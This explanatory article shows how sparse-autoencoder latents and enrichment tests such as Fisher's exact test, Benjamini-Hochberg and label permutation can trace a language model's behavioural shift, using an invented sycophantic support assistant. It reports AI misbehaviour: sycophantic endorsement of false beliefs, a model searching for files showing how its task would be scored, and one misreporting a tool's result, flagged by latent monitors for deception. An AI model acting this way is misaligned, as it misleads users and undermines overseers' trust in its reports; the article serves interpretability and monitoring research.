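# Finding the internal features behind a change in a model's behaviour from a few flagged outputs

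## What does it mean for an internal feature to drive a change in behaviour?

Developers update the large language models behind their products every few months, and sometimes a new version starts doing something nobody intended. Investigators can see the problem in the model's answers, but they can't tell from the answers alone which part of its computation produced them. They can use mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, to look for an internal feature that drove the behavioural shift, meaning a change in how often a model shows a behaviour between two versions or two conditions. Saying that a feature "drove" a shift can mean several things, some of them much stronger claims than others.

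One well-documented shift in behaviour came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a version that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Offline evaluations had generally looked good, as had a small trial with users, though some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI began rolling the update back within three days. Its early explanation was that several training changes, including a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. The post did not discuss what had changed inside the model.

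In a similar, invented case, a software company runs a support assistant on a language model. Customers often have mistaken beliefs, such as that cancelling a subscription also deletes their stored files. The old version corrected them, but after an update the assistant starts agreeing that the files are gone. Reviewers find 12 such answers. These are the flagged outputs, meaning responses that a person or an automated check has marked as showing the unwanted behaviour. The team compares them with 12 responses that don't show the behaviour, called comparison outputs. It can run both versions of the model, and it has a dictionary of 32,768 internal patterns to search for a cause of the change.

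### From activations to latents

Inside the model each token becomes a list of numbers, and the model's layers rewrite that list in turn. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the standard arrangement. A layer contains attention heads, which mostly move information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units called neurons that works on each position separately. Both add their results to a running total known as the residual stream:

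$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer ($\ell$) for one token. If each activation in the invented assistant has 2,048 numbers, a 200-token answer produces 409,600 numbers at a single layer.

Reading neurons one at a time mostly fails because single neurons often respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, which researchers call polysemanticity. A feature here is a concept or pattern, such as "the customer is angry", and its direction is a fixed proportion among the neurons' activations. The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons can also arise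 without it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case. If two perpendicular feature directions, each aligned with one neuron, are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, although the directions still do not overlap.

A toy case adapted from the same survey shows both the difficulty and a remedy. Each activation has only two numbers, and three features share the plane, 120 degrees apart:

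- stored files: (1, 0)
- agreeing with the customer: (−0.5, 0.87)
- apologising: (−0.5, −0.87)

A token that carries agreement at strength 2 has the activation (−1, 1.73). The first number alone is not enough to tell agreement from apology, because apology at strength 2 also gives −1. Multiplying the activation by each direction, number by number, and adding up the products gives −1 for stored files, 2 for agreement and −1 for apology. Setting the negative values to zero leaves only agreement, at strength 2. Multiplying the agreement direction by 2 gives back the original activation.

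A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this with learned directions and on a far larger scale. It is a network that researchers train to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary. One unit of the dictionary, with its direction and its strength on each token, is a latent. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied SAEs to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. In their notation, lightly simplified, the encoder computes the strength of latent $i$ on an activation $x$:

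$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^{\text{enc}} \cdot x + b_i^{\text{enc}})$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents that remain:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i^{\text{dec}}$$

The vectors $w$ and the offsets $b$ are learned, and $w_i^{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of latent $i$. Training penalises the distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. It also penalises the total strength of the latents, so most latents stay at zero on any given token. In the toy plane, each latent's encoder and decoder vectors are the same, and the offsets are zero.

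Rewriting an activation in terms of latents loses part of it. If stored files and agreement are both present at strength 2, the toy activation is (1, 1.73). The encoder then gives each of them strength 1, and the decoder returns (0.5, 0.87), half the original activation. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A search through latents will miss any cause that lies in the part of the activation that isn't reconstructed.

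An investigator could attribute the change to other units, such as neurons or attention heads. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of the subnetworks behind particular tasks, counts 239,616 MLP neurons and 234 larger components in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. Attention heads are few enough to test one by one, but a head is a coarse unit. Another option is a direction, such as the average activation on the flagged outputs minus the average on the comparison outputs. This vector blends whatever differs between the two sets, including topic and length.

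Latents are the usual choice because they are available before anyone has a hypothesis, and because people can often tell what a latent represents from the texts that activate it. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes (simple detectors) without known labels. Latents also pick out different things than neurons do. For 82% of the latents that Templeton and colleagues sampled, no neuron in an earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent's activity. Randomly chosen latents also scored as more interpretable than randomly chosen neurons.

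That argument has weakened a little. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 200 MLP neurons accounted for nearly all of the behaviour. This is about as few units as an explanation using latents needs, and using neurons adds no reconstruction error and requires no extra training. But verb agreement is a narrow task with a known right answer. For a vaguer change in behaviour, with two dozen texts as evidence, a dictionary of mostly interpretable latents is still a sensible place to start.

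### Three claims in one verb

Suppose the team runs the flagged outputs through its SAE and finds that latent 9,041 fires in all 12. Other texts on which it fires suggest that the feature it represents is the assistant restating what the customer believes. Someone writes in the incident log that latent 9,041 drives the new behaviour. This could mean that the latent is active when the behaviour occurs, which is all the team has evidence for so far. It could also mean that changing the latent would change the output, or that a change in the latent between the old version and the new one explains the shift in behaviour.

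A record of where a latent fires is enough to show that its activity is associated with the behaviour, as long as the record covers outputs with and without the behaviour. An enrichment test checks whether the latent fires in a larger share of flagged outputs than of comparison outputs. However good the record is, it does not show that the latent influences the behaviour. Shi and colleagues rank claims on a six-level scale. Detecting a feature in an activation is the lowest level, and a claim reaches the fifth only if altering the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway.

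Templeton and colleagues tested separately what one latent represents and whether it affects behaviour. The latent responded to a misspelt variable in Python, C and Scheme, and to division by zero, but not to a typo in English prose. They concluded that it represents errors in code, and then changed its value to see how the model's output changed. When they forced it to a high value on correct code, the model produced an error message for a bug that did not exist. When they forced it far below zero on faulty code, the model gave the result the code would have had without the bug.

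Many latents would fail the second kind of experiment. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave latents from two Gemma 2 models two scores. The first measures how well the tokens that trigger a latent match the tokens associated with its direction. The second measures how much boosting the latent raises the probability that the model produces those associated tokens. Latents rarely scored high on both. For example, a latent in layer 8 fires strongly on the word "primary", but boosting it did not steer the text usefully. At high strength the model just repeated "school", as though the previous word had been "primary".

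How strongly a latent fires is also a poor guide to its influence. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Latents for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five whose removal most affected the answer, yet they ranked only 97th and 70th by activity. Three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effect. They call the example somewhat cherry-picked, so this three-in-ten overlap is weak evidence about other cases.

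A claim of influence therefore needs an intervention. In ablation, the investigator removes a latent's contribution, or sets it to its average, and observes the output. In steering, the investigator adds or subtracts the latent's direction during generation. Steering can show that a latent is able to produce a behaviour even where the latent is normally off, which is weaker than showing that it contributed to the flagged outputs. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) similarly distinguish latents that could cause a completion from latents that did, in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. One of the OpenAI models they studied sometimes validated users' beliefs in an undesired way, much as the invented assistant does.

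The team now ablates latent 9,041 in the new version and generates fresh answers to the customers' messages. Before the ablation, 60% of the answers endorse the mistaken belief, and afterwards 59% do. The assistant restates a customer's belief whether it goes on to confirm it or correct it, so the latent is active in both cases and has almost no effect on which one happens. The team also runs identical conversations through both versions and finds the latent equally strong in each, so a change in the latent can't explain the shift.

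A feature can also influence a behaviour without being the reason it changed. Suppose latent 20,377 fires when a customer asks for confirmation ("is that right?"). Ablating it in the new version cuts endorsements of mistaken beliefs from 60% to 25%, so the behaviour depends on this latent. But it fires just as strongly in the old version, which endorsed mistaken beliefs only 5% of the time. Something else must therefore explain the increase, perhaps a change in how later layers use the same signal.

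The latent that changed may not be active in any of the flagged outputs. Suppose one latent normally fires when the assistant is about to correct a customer, but after the update it stays inactive in all 12 flagged outputs. A search confined to active latents will miss it. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports something similar in models that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Some latents had become less active, and steering them back up could re-align the models. Yet many of the latents that did this best had only a limited ability to push the original model toward misalignment when steered down. A latent that can repair the updated model therefore did not necessarily cause the problem.

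Evidence about the shift must come from both versions of the model. Model diffing, which compares two models' internal features, can show that a latent's strength differs between them on the same text. But an update changes many things at once, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn that the latents with the largest differences in activation don't necessarily cause the behaviour. The stronger test is to restore the latent's old strength in the new version and see whether the endorsements stop, then set it to its new strength in the old version and see whether they begin.

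### Twelve outputs and 32,768 candidates

Counting alone will pick out some latents that have nothing to do with the behaviour. Suppose, unrealistically, that every latent is unrelated to the behaviour and fires in a random half of all outputs. The chance that a given latent fires in all 12 flagged outputs is then 1 in 4,096, so about eight of 32,768 latents would do so by luck. Real latents vary widely in how often they fire, and related ones tend to fire together, so the true figure could be quite different, but 24 texts are still very few for choosing among so many candidates. Comparing an input with an altered copy of it can still leave many candidates. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used SAEs at the layers of Gemma-2-2B and found that roughly 10,700 to 31,100 latents per example changed their activation between the two.

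Intervening on every latent takes a lot of compute. Ablating each latent separately on each of the 12 flagged outputs would require 393,216 passes through the model, even before anyone generated and graded new answers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing, who typically use a dictionary of 2 million latents, avoided this by using attribution, a gradient-based estimate of how much the output would change if a latent's contribution changed. They used it to choose 100 latents for steering. For the model that validated users' beliefs, they also had 148 pairs of undesirable and appropriate completions, with both completions in a pair coming from the same prompt. The support team has only its 12 flagged outputs, so its shortlist will depend heavily on which customers wrote in. If nine of them asked about deleted files, every latent related to file deletion will look suspicious until the team compares those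 answers with others on the same subject.

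## What should the flagged outputs be compared with?

Nine of the support team's 12 flagged outputs are about deleted files. If only 5% of the assistant's conversations are on that topic, 12 random comparison outputs will probably include at most one about it, and latents for file deletion will stand out for that reason alone. The topic is a confounder, a difference between the two sets that accompanies the behaviour without causing it.

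SAE comparisons readily pick up confounders. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, built sets of texts with a known difference, such as film descriptions from different genres or one model's answers in different tones. They ranked latents by how much more often each fired in one set than in the other. The top latent was one for slang in the casual tone and one for dramatic confrontations in action films. The five highest latents matched the known difference with an average score of 0.75 for genre and 0.8 for tone, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). So if the flagged outputs differ from the comparison outputs in topic or tone, latents for topic or tone will probably rank highest on the team's list.

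The team has four realistic sources of comparison outputs:

| Comparison set | Held fixed | Still different | Latents that could come up wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version's other answers to the same messages | Model, topic, usually language | Length, tone, stock phrases | Warm openings, cheerful sign-offs |
| Old version's answers to the same messages | Topic, usually language | Everything else the update changed, often length and tone | Bullet points, offers of further help |
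| Answers to hand-built contrasting prompts | Whatever the team writes to match | The wording that creates the contrast, often tone | Praise, exclamation marks |
| Large sample of ordinary traffic | Model only | Topic, length, language, tone | File deletion, or German if several flagged customers wrote in German |

### Matching the prompts

Language models pick their words partly at random, so the team can send the new version the same message several times and get different answers. If its 60% endorsement rate holds for every message, five answers will include at least one without the behaviour about 92% of the time. This gives the team same-prompt pairs like OpenAI's. Someone has to read the new answers before using them for comparison, because about seven in every 12 will show the behaviour even though nobody has flagged them.

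Matching the prompts controls for topic but also hides some real causes. A language model reads from left to right, so its activations on a customer's message are the same whatever it writes next. Latent 20,377, which fires when a customer asks for confirmation, will therefore be equally active in both sets, even though many of the endorsements depend on it. The team would notice it only by comparing different prompts.

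The old version rarely endorsed mistaken beliefs, so nearly all its answers to the 12 messages will be usable. But they will also differ from the flagged outputs in every other way that the update changed the model. Jiang and colleagues ran several models' answers to the same prompts through a single "reader" model and its SAE, so that one dictionary covered all the texts. Grok-4's answers invited further interaction 46 percentage points more often than those of other leading models. OpenAI's models began adding personalised offers of follow-up help with GPT-4.1. If the support assistant began making such offers after its update, a latent for them could fire in all 12 flagged outputs and in none of the old answers. The team can check whether the latent fires just as often in the new version's correct answers. If it does, it probably reflects the new version's general style.

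Length causes a similar problem. Suppose the new version writes 240 tokens where the old one wrote 80, and a latent fires at random on one token in 200. The chance that it fires at least once in an answer of $T$ tokens is $1 - 0.995^T$, which is 33% for the short answers and 70% for the long ones. The team would expect it to fire in about eight of the flagged outputs and four of the comparison outputs. Using only the first 80 tokens of every answer removes this gap but misses anything that happens later.

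### Building the contrast by hand

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, tried hand-built contrasts on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They wrote pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation. One prompt told the model to flatter users and avoid disagreement even when they were wrong, and the other asked for honesty. The model answered 20 questions under five such pairs. A second model scored the answers so that the researchers could drop those that did not follow the instruction.

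They then ranked the latents by the ratio of their average activations under the two kinds of prompt. With one SAE, the top three latents represented friendly farewells, workplace praise and motivational pep talks. Enthusiastic agreement with the user came ninth. With another SAE, a latent for exclamation marks and closing punctuation came sixth. The instruction had asked for both flattery and agreement, but most of the listed latents represented flattery or general warmth.

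The support team wants to find agreement with mistaken beliefs, which is different from flattery. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) notes that agreement and praise can each occur without the other. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found the same separation inside several models. They calculated a difference-of-averages direction for each behaviour, and the praise direction was nearly perpendicular to the agreement directions in every layer.

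Their experiment also suggests a better contrast. They varied whether the user's claim was true, which separates sycophantic agreement (the claim is false and the model repeats it) from genuine agreement (the claim is true). They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer, so that they would not mistake gaps in its knowledge for sycophancy. The support team should run this check too. If the new version wrongly answers that cancelling deletes stored files even when the customer has expressed no opinion, the update has damaged the model's factual knowledge, and the team would be wrong to search for an agreement feature.

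The team can then add a second comparison set, in which customers are right and the assistant confirms it. A latent for confirming what a customer said will stand out when the flagged outputs are compared with the corrections, but not when they are compared with these answers. That is useful if the latent is active in the flagged outputs but didn't cause the change. But if the update simply strengthened a general tendency to agree, the second comparison would hide the true cause.

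In the early layers that Vennemeyer and colleagues examined, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. A team searching an early layer may therefore find only one agreement signal, active in both sets. It makes sense to use both comparison sets in a middle layer and to list separately the agreement latents that stand out only in the comparison with the corrections.

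Ordinary traffic is a poor main comparison, but it shows how common each latent is. A latent that fires in 10% of all answers has a 28% chance of being absent from 12 comparison outputs, and would then look as rare as one that fires in 0.1%. A few thousand ordinary answers would be enough to tell the two apart. Der and colleagues used held-out conversations this way, discarding any latent active in more than 20% of them.

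### Turning tokens into one number per output

A 200-token answer has 200 strengths for each of 32,768 latents, or about 6.6 million values, most of them zero. To compare outputs, the team needs one number per latent per output. Researchers call this step pooling. If $a_{i,t}$ is the strength of latent $i$ on token $t$, the usual choices are:

$$\text{fired}_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_{i,t} > 0 \text{ for any } t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad \text{max}_i = \max_t a_{i,t} \qquad \text{mean}_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{i,t}$$

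Suppose latent A fires at strength 6 on one token of the answer, and latent B fires at strength 0.5 on 120 tokens. Both fired, so the yes-or-no measure scores them equally. A scores 6 and B scores 0.5 by maximum, but A scores 0.03 and B scores 0.3 by mean. A search for the strongest latents would therefore pick A if it used the maximum and B if it used the mean.

The maximum tends to work better than the mean when the evidence sits in a few tokens of a long text. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared ways of detecting hallucinations in long answers by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a bad answer above a good one. The maximum beat the mean in all six conditions, and for one model its lead grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points when the length limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) were likewise concerned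 that averaging dilutes a harmful passage in a long text when detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. One of their detectors uses the highest-scoring tokens. Another takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so a single odd token counts for less.

The best way to summarise activations across tokens varies on other tasks. *Latent Terms* (2026) used SAE latents for document search and got slightly better results with sums than with maximums, probably because a sum includes repeated weak activations. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the maximum was best for two of three classification tasks and the final token's activation was best for the third. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found the maximum worse than the final token in every case, but its detectors were trained only on final tokens,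 which biased the test against the maximum.

The yes-or-no measure also has some support. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) found that it classified texts better than word counts and ordinary probes did. Jiang and colleagues use it too, though they say the choice needs better benchmarking. None of this work involved trying to find the cause of a behaviour from a dozen outputs.

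For the support team, "fired at all" is a reasonable default once the answers are of similar length, because one extreme activation can't dominate and the results are easy to count. The team should settle on it before looking at the results, because trying all three measures and keeping the most striking result makes a chance finding more likely.

### Averaging before the SAE

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a June collection of preliminary results, describes an SAE that needs no pooling afterwards. The work is by Der and colleagues, whose full paper gives the details. They average the model's activations over all the tokens in one turn, meaning one message from the user or the assistant, and train the SAE to reconstruct that average:

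$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t$$

Their dictionary has 32,768 latents, as many as the support team's, and about 128 are active at once. For a 200-token answer, the turn-averaged SAE gives about 128 active values, while a per-token SAE with the same settings gives about 25,600. Averaging also shifts what the latents represent towards topics or manners that persist through the answer, because patterns tied to particular words vary from token to token and mostly cancel out.

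An ordinary SAE reconstructed averages poorly, so the researchers trained a new one on averages. The ordinary SAE's squared error was 0.355 of the squared size of the input, compared with 0.097 for the new one. Training took about an hour and a half on four high-end processors, so the support team could probably train its own.

In one example, the model wrongly claimed that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 (the answer is 88). The strongest per-token latents concerned digits and arithmetic. The turn-averaged SAE had active latents for incorrect answers to number puzzles and for confidently stating false facts. Latents like these would help the support team more than one for the word "files".

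Two tests compared the SAEs more systematically, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge. In the first, the judge read descriptions of a turn's active latents and had to pick that turn out of ten. It was correct 74% of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95% of the time with per-token latents, which often point to specific words. In the second, the judge chose which list of latents described a turn more completely, and preferred the turn-averaged list 77% of the time. The full paper reports a 79.7% preference over per-token latents pooled by maximum.

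The preference figure is somewhat unreliable. Der and colleagues found that it fell to 50.6%, about chance, when they supplied the opening words of the judge's reply. With a smaller judge it was 68% or 84%, depending on whether they supplied those words. Language models also wrote the descriptions of the latents. The lower score at telling turns apart matters less to the support team, because it mostly wants to ignore wording specific to one conversation. But if the update had taught the assistant a single harmful phrase, averaging over the whole answer could hide it.

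### How the outputs came to be flagged

The result also depends on who or what flags the outputs, because reviewers may notice some forms of a behaviour more easily than others. *Sycophantic Praise* cites a finding that experts recognised unwarranted praise as sycophantic more consistently than many other behaviours. If the support team's reviewers share this tendency, they will catch the gushing endorsements and miss the curt ones, and latents for warmth will look responsible for the change. Wrong flags also add noise, which raises the number of outputs needed.

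A harder problem arises when latents are used to flag outputs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes such a monitor. An automated pipeline built contrasting pairs of texts and used them to find latents for chosen concepts, including deception, distress and awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic tracked those latents on a fraction of the transcripts from the later stages of training, and a Claude-based pipeline filtered the flagged transcripts for notable or concerning cases.

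Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published two months later, describes a fuller method. Anthropic flagged a transcript if a latent's maximum activation on it reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts. Anthropic removed groups in which the latent had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction, and people reviewed the most concerning groups. The method flagged one transcript because a "strategic manipulation" latent fired while the model searched for files that might show how its task would be scored.

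Flagging transcripts by the activity of monitored latents is a sensible way to find ones worth reading, but it would be a mistake to then look for latents that are unusually active in those transcripts. The monitored latents would rank highest because the transcripts were selected for those latents' activity, and latents that tend to fire alongside them would also rank highly. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also added latents that had stood out in earlier investigations to the watch list, so the results of one investigation could affect which transcripts were selected for the next.

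Suppose the support team had monitored latent 9,041, the bystander that fires when the assistant restates a customer's belief. Out of 10,000 answers, the monitor picks the 100 with the highest activations, and reviewers find 12 that endorse a mistaken belief. The latent is in its top 1% in all 12, whereas 12 random answers would contain 0.12 such cases on average. The monitor's selection guarantees this difference, however careful the reviewers are, because they only saw answers in which the latent was high. If a fifth of customers are mistaken and the assistant endorses 60% of their mistaken beliefs, 100 random answers would also contain about 12 endorsements, so the difference is no evidence that the latent is linked to endorsement.

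It is better to sample answers without regard to their activations and flag them from the text alone. If the team instead took its comparison outputs from the 88 answers that the monitor picked and the reviewers cleared, latent 9,041 would be high in both sets and would drop off the list. The team could still look for other latents, but it would learn nothing about 9,041 or about endorsements that occur without it.

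The Opus 4.6 card describes a case that was found through the model's behaviour. During an automated audit, a tool returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Anthropic examined the model's internals only afterwards, and found that latents for deception and mistakes were active. Because those latents had not been used to select the case, their activity was new evidence about it.

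## Which features appear more often in the flagged outputs than chance would allow?

The support team now has 12 flagged outputs and 12 comparison outputs, and it knows which latents fired at least once in each output. To test for enrichment, it has to work out how much a latent's counts must differ between the two groups before chance becomes a poor explanation.

### Testing one latent

Suppose latent 14,702 seems to represent telling customers that they have understood correctly. It fires in nine flagged outputs and one comparison output:

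| | Fired | Did not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged outputs | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Comparison outputs | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Total | 10 | 14 | 24 |

If the latent were unrelated to the flags, every set of 10 outputs from the 24 would be equally likely to be the set in which it fired. There are 1,961,256 such sets. Exactly nine of the 10 outputs are flagged in 2,640 of them, because there are 220 ways to choose nine of the 12 flagged outputs and 12 ways to choose one of the 12 comparison outputs. All 10 are flagged in another 66. The chance of nine or more is therefore 2,706 / 1,961,256, or about 0.0014.

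This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this uneven if the latent is unrelated to the flags. For a latent that fires in $K$ of $N$ outputs, where $n$ outputs are flagged and the latent fires in $a$ of those, the general formula is:

$$p = \sum_{x=a}^{\min(K,n)} \frac{\binom{n}{x}\binom{N-n}{K-x}}{\binom{N}{K}}$$

The fractions are hypergeometric probabilities, and the test is Fisher's exact test. It treats the total number of firings as fixed, so the team doesn't need to know how common the latent is in ordinary traffic. Latent 9,041, the one for restating a customer's belief, fires in all 12 flagged outputs. If it also fires in 11 of the 12 comparison outputs, its p-value is 0.5.

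The formula only detects latents that fire too often in the flagged outputs. Suppose the update suppressed the latent that normally fires before a correction, so that it fires in none of the flagged outputs and 10 of the comparison outputs. The same test in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.00003. A team that searches in both directions should double its p-values, because testing each latent twice roughly doubles the chance of a false positive.

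A p-value measures the strength of the evidence, and the odds ratio measures the size of the difference. The odds that latent 14,702 fires are 9 to 3 in the flagged outputs and 1 to 11 in the comparison outputs, so the odds ratio is 3 ÷ (1/11) = 33. If the latent had fired in no comparison outputs, this calculation would divide by zero. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts:

$$\text{smoothed odds ratio} = \frac{9.5 / 3.5}{1.5 / 11.5} \approx 21$$

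The estimate is very rough because there are so few outputs, and its approximate 95% interval runs from 2.6 to 170. A large odds ratio can also come from very little evidence. For example, a latent that fires in three flagged outputs and no comparison outputs has a smoothed odds ratio of about 9 but a p-value of 0.11.

Neither number gives the effect of changing the latent. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that association scores of this kind do not in general determine the effect of an intervention.

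### Testing the whole dictionary

Latent 14,702 has a p-value of 0.0014, but the team tested 32,768 latents. If none of them were related to the flags, we would still expect up to 32,768 × 0.00138, or about 45, to have p-values at least that low by chance. The p-value would be good evidence if the team had picked this latent in advance.

The true number is probably lower because the possible p-values come in steps. For a latent that fires in 12 of the 24 outputs, a split of 10 to 2 gives 0.0017, just above the 0.0014 cutoff, and the next split, 11 to 1, gives 0.00005. Latents that fire in very few outputs can't reach 0.0014 whatever the split.

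The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false finding to 5% across 32,768 tests, the limit for each p-value is 0.05 / 32,768, or about 0.0000015. With 12 outputs on each side, only a latent that fires in every flagged output and no comparison output passes, with a p-value of 0.0000004. A single exception raises the p-value to 0.0000048, which is above the limit.

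This is stricter than the team needs, because it plans to examine every latent on its shortlist anyway and can afford a few false leads. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all findings reported. With a rate of 10%, the steps are:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the latent at rank $k$ a limit of $k \times 0.1 / 32{,}768$.
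3. Find the largest rank whose p-value is within its limit.
4. Report that latent and every latent ranked above it.

Here is how this might look for the five highest-ranked latents, with p-values and limits in millionths:

| Rank | Fired in flagged / comparison | p-value | Limit | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 / 1 | 4.8 | 3.1 | No |
| 2 | 11 / 0 | 4.8 | 6.1 | Yes |
| 3 | 10 / 0 | 34 | 9.2 | No |
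| 4 | 11 / 1 | 54 | 12.2 | No |
| 5 | 9 / 1 | 1,380 | 15.3 | No |

The team reports the top two latents, including the one that missed its own limit. If every latent were unrelated to the flags, the team would expect at most 0.16 latents with p-values this small. It found two, and 0.16 is about 8% of two, within the 10% target. Latent 14,702, at rank 5, is far from qualifying, because at least 453 latents would need p-values as small as its own.

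The false discovery rate is an average over many analyses, so both latents on this list could be false positives. The standard guarantee on that rate also assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways.

The Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections can disagree on real data. *Bayesian Nonparametric Factor Analysis via Marginalized Dirichlet Process Column Clustering* (2026) tested eight lists of genes for overlap with 50 known gene sets. One overlap, with a set linked to transplant rejection, failed Bonferroni but would have passed Benjamini-Hochberg.

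Testing fewer latents makes both limits easier to meet. If only 8,000 latents fire anywhere in the 24 outputs, the team can ignore the rest, because a latent that never fires can't be enriched. The Bonferroni limit rises to 6.3 millionths, so the top two latents in the table pass. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, the limit at rank 3 becomes 37.5 millionths, and the third latent passes too. The team must choose which latents to drop without looking at which outputs are flagged. If it dropped the latents absent from the flagged outputs, the remaining p-values would be too small.

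It could also read the latents' descriptions before running any tests and pick 20 that represent agreement or confirmation. The Bonferroni limit for 20 tests is 0.0025, and latent 14,702 would pass. This works only if nobody has seen which latents fire in the flagged outputs.

### An example from proteins

Biologists have used these steps on SAE latents with much more data. In *Generative Modeling of Intrinsically Disordered Protein Regions by Reinforcing Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Liu, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on stretches of protein that don't fold into a fixed shape, then trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on its activations. They looked for latents associated with particular functions, such as belonging to one compartment of the cell. For each of six compartments, they compared 101 to 846 positive sequences with 100,000 others of similar length. They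 counted a latent as firing if it was active at any position in the sequence.

They did not add up exact probabilities. They measured how many standard deviations each latent's count was from the average that the hypergeometric distribution predicts:

$$\mu = \frac{nK}{N}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{K(N-K)\,n(N-n)}{N^2(N-1)}, \qquad Z = \frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}$$

They converted $Z$ to a two-sided p-value and applied Benjamini-Hochberg. The exact sum is a better choice for the support team, because it is easy to compute for 24 outputs and the normal approximation can make a result look too significant. For latent 14,702, the predicted average is 5 and the standard deviation is 1.23, so $Z$ is 3.24. The normal approximation then gives a one-sided p-value of 0.0006, less than half the exact figure.

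Liu and colleagues then kept only the latents that passed at a false discovery rate of 0.1%, had a smoothed odds ratio above 2, and fired in at least 5% of the positive sequences. They also dropped latents that mostly peaked at the edges of a sequence, since these were probably artefacts of cutting the sequence out of its protein. They ranked the remaining latents by odds ratio and kept the top 30. Many of the highest-ranked latents matched sequence patterns that biologists had already linked to the function, which suggests the list was not mostly noise.

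With 12 flagged outputs, the 5% filter would be useless, because one output is 8% of the set and any latent that fires there would pass. The 0.1% rate would be very hard to meet. If the only enriched latents were ones that separated the two sets perfectly, there would have to be at least 13 of them for any to pass. If each had a single exception, there would have to be at least 158.

Ranking by odds ratio also favours rare latents. A latent that fires in 5% of positive sequences and 0.1% of the others has an odds ratio of about 53. One that fires in 80% of positive sequences and 20% of the others has an odds ratio of 16, although it covers far more of the positive set. In the protein study, natural sequences with a given function activated on average only 21% of the 30 latents selected for it. The support team wants to explain most of its flagged outputs, so it should also rank latents by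 the share of flagged outputs in which they fire.

### Shuffling the labels

The Bonferroni correction counts every latent as a separate chance to be lucky. But latents often fire together. If 20 latents for polite phrasing always appear in the same outputs, they amount to one chance, and dividing by 20 is too harsh. Label permutation avoids this by measuring luck directly on the team's own data:

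1. Keep the record of which latents fired in each output.
2. Assign the 12 "flagged" labels to the 24 outputs at random.
3. Recalculate the p-value of every latent and write down the smallest.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times.

A latent's corrected p-value is the share of shuffles in which the smallest p-value was no larger than the latent's p-value in the real data. Suppose latent 14,702 has a p-value of 0.0014, and at least one latent reaches that value or lower in 9,100 of the 10,000 shuffles. Its corrected p-value is then 0.91, and the team has no reason to single it out. If a perfect split turns up in only 30 shuffles, a latent with a perfect split has a corrected p-value of 0.003. Latents that fire together in the real data still fire together in every shuffle, so the correction accounts for their correlation.

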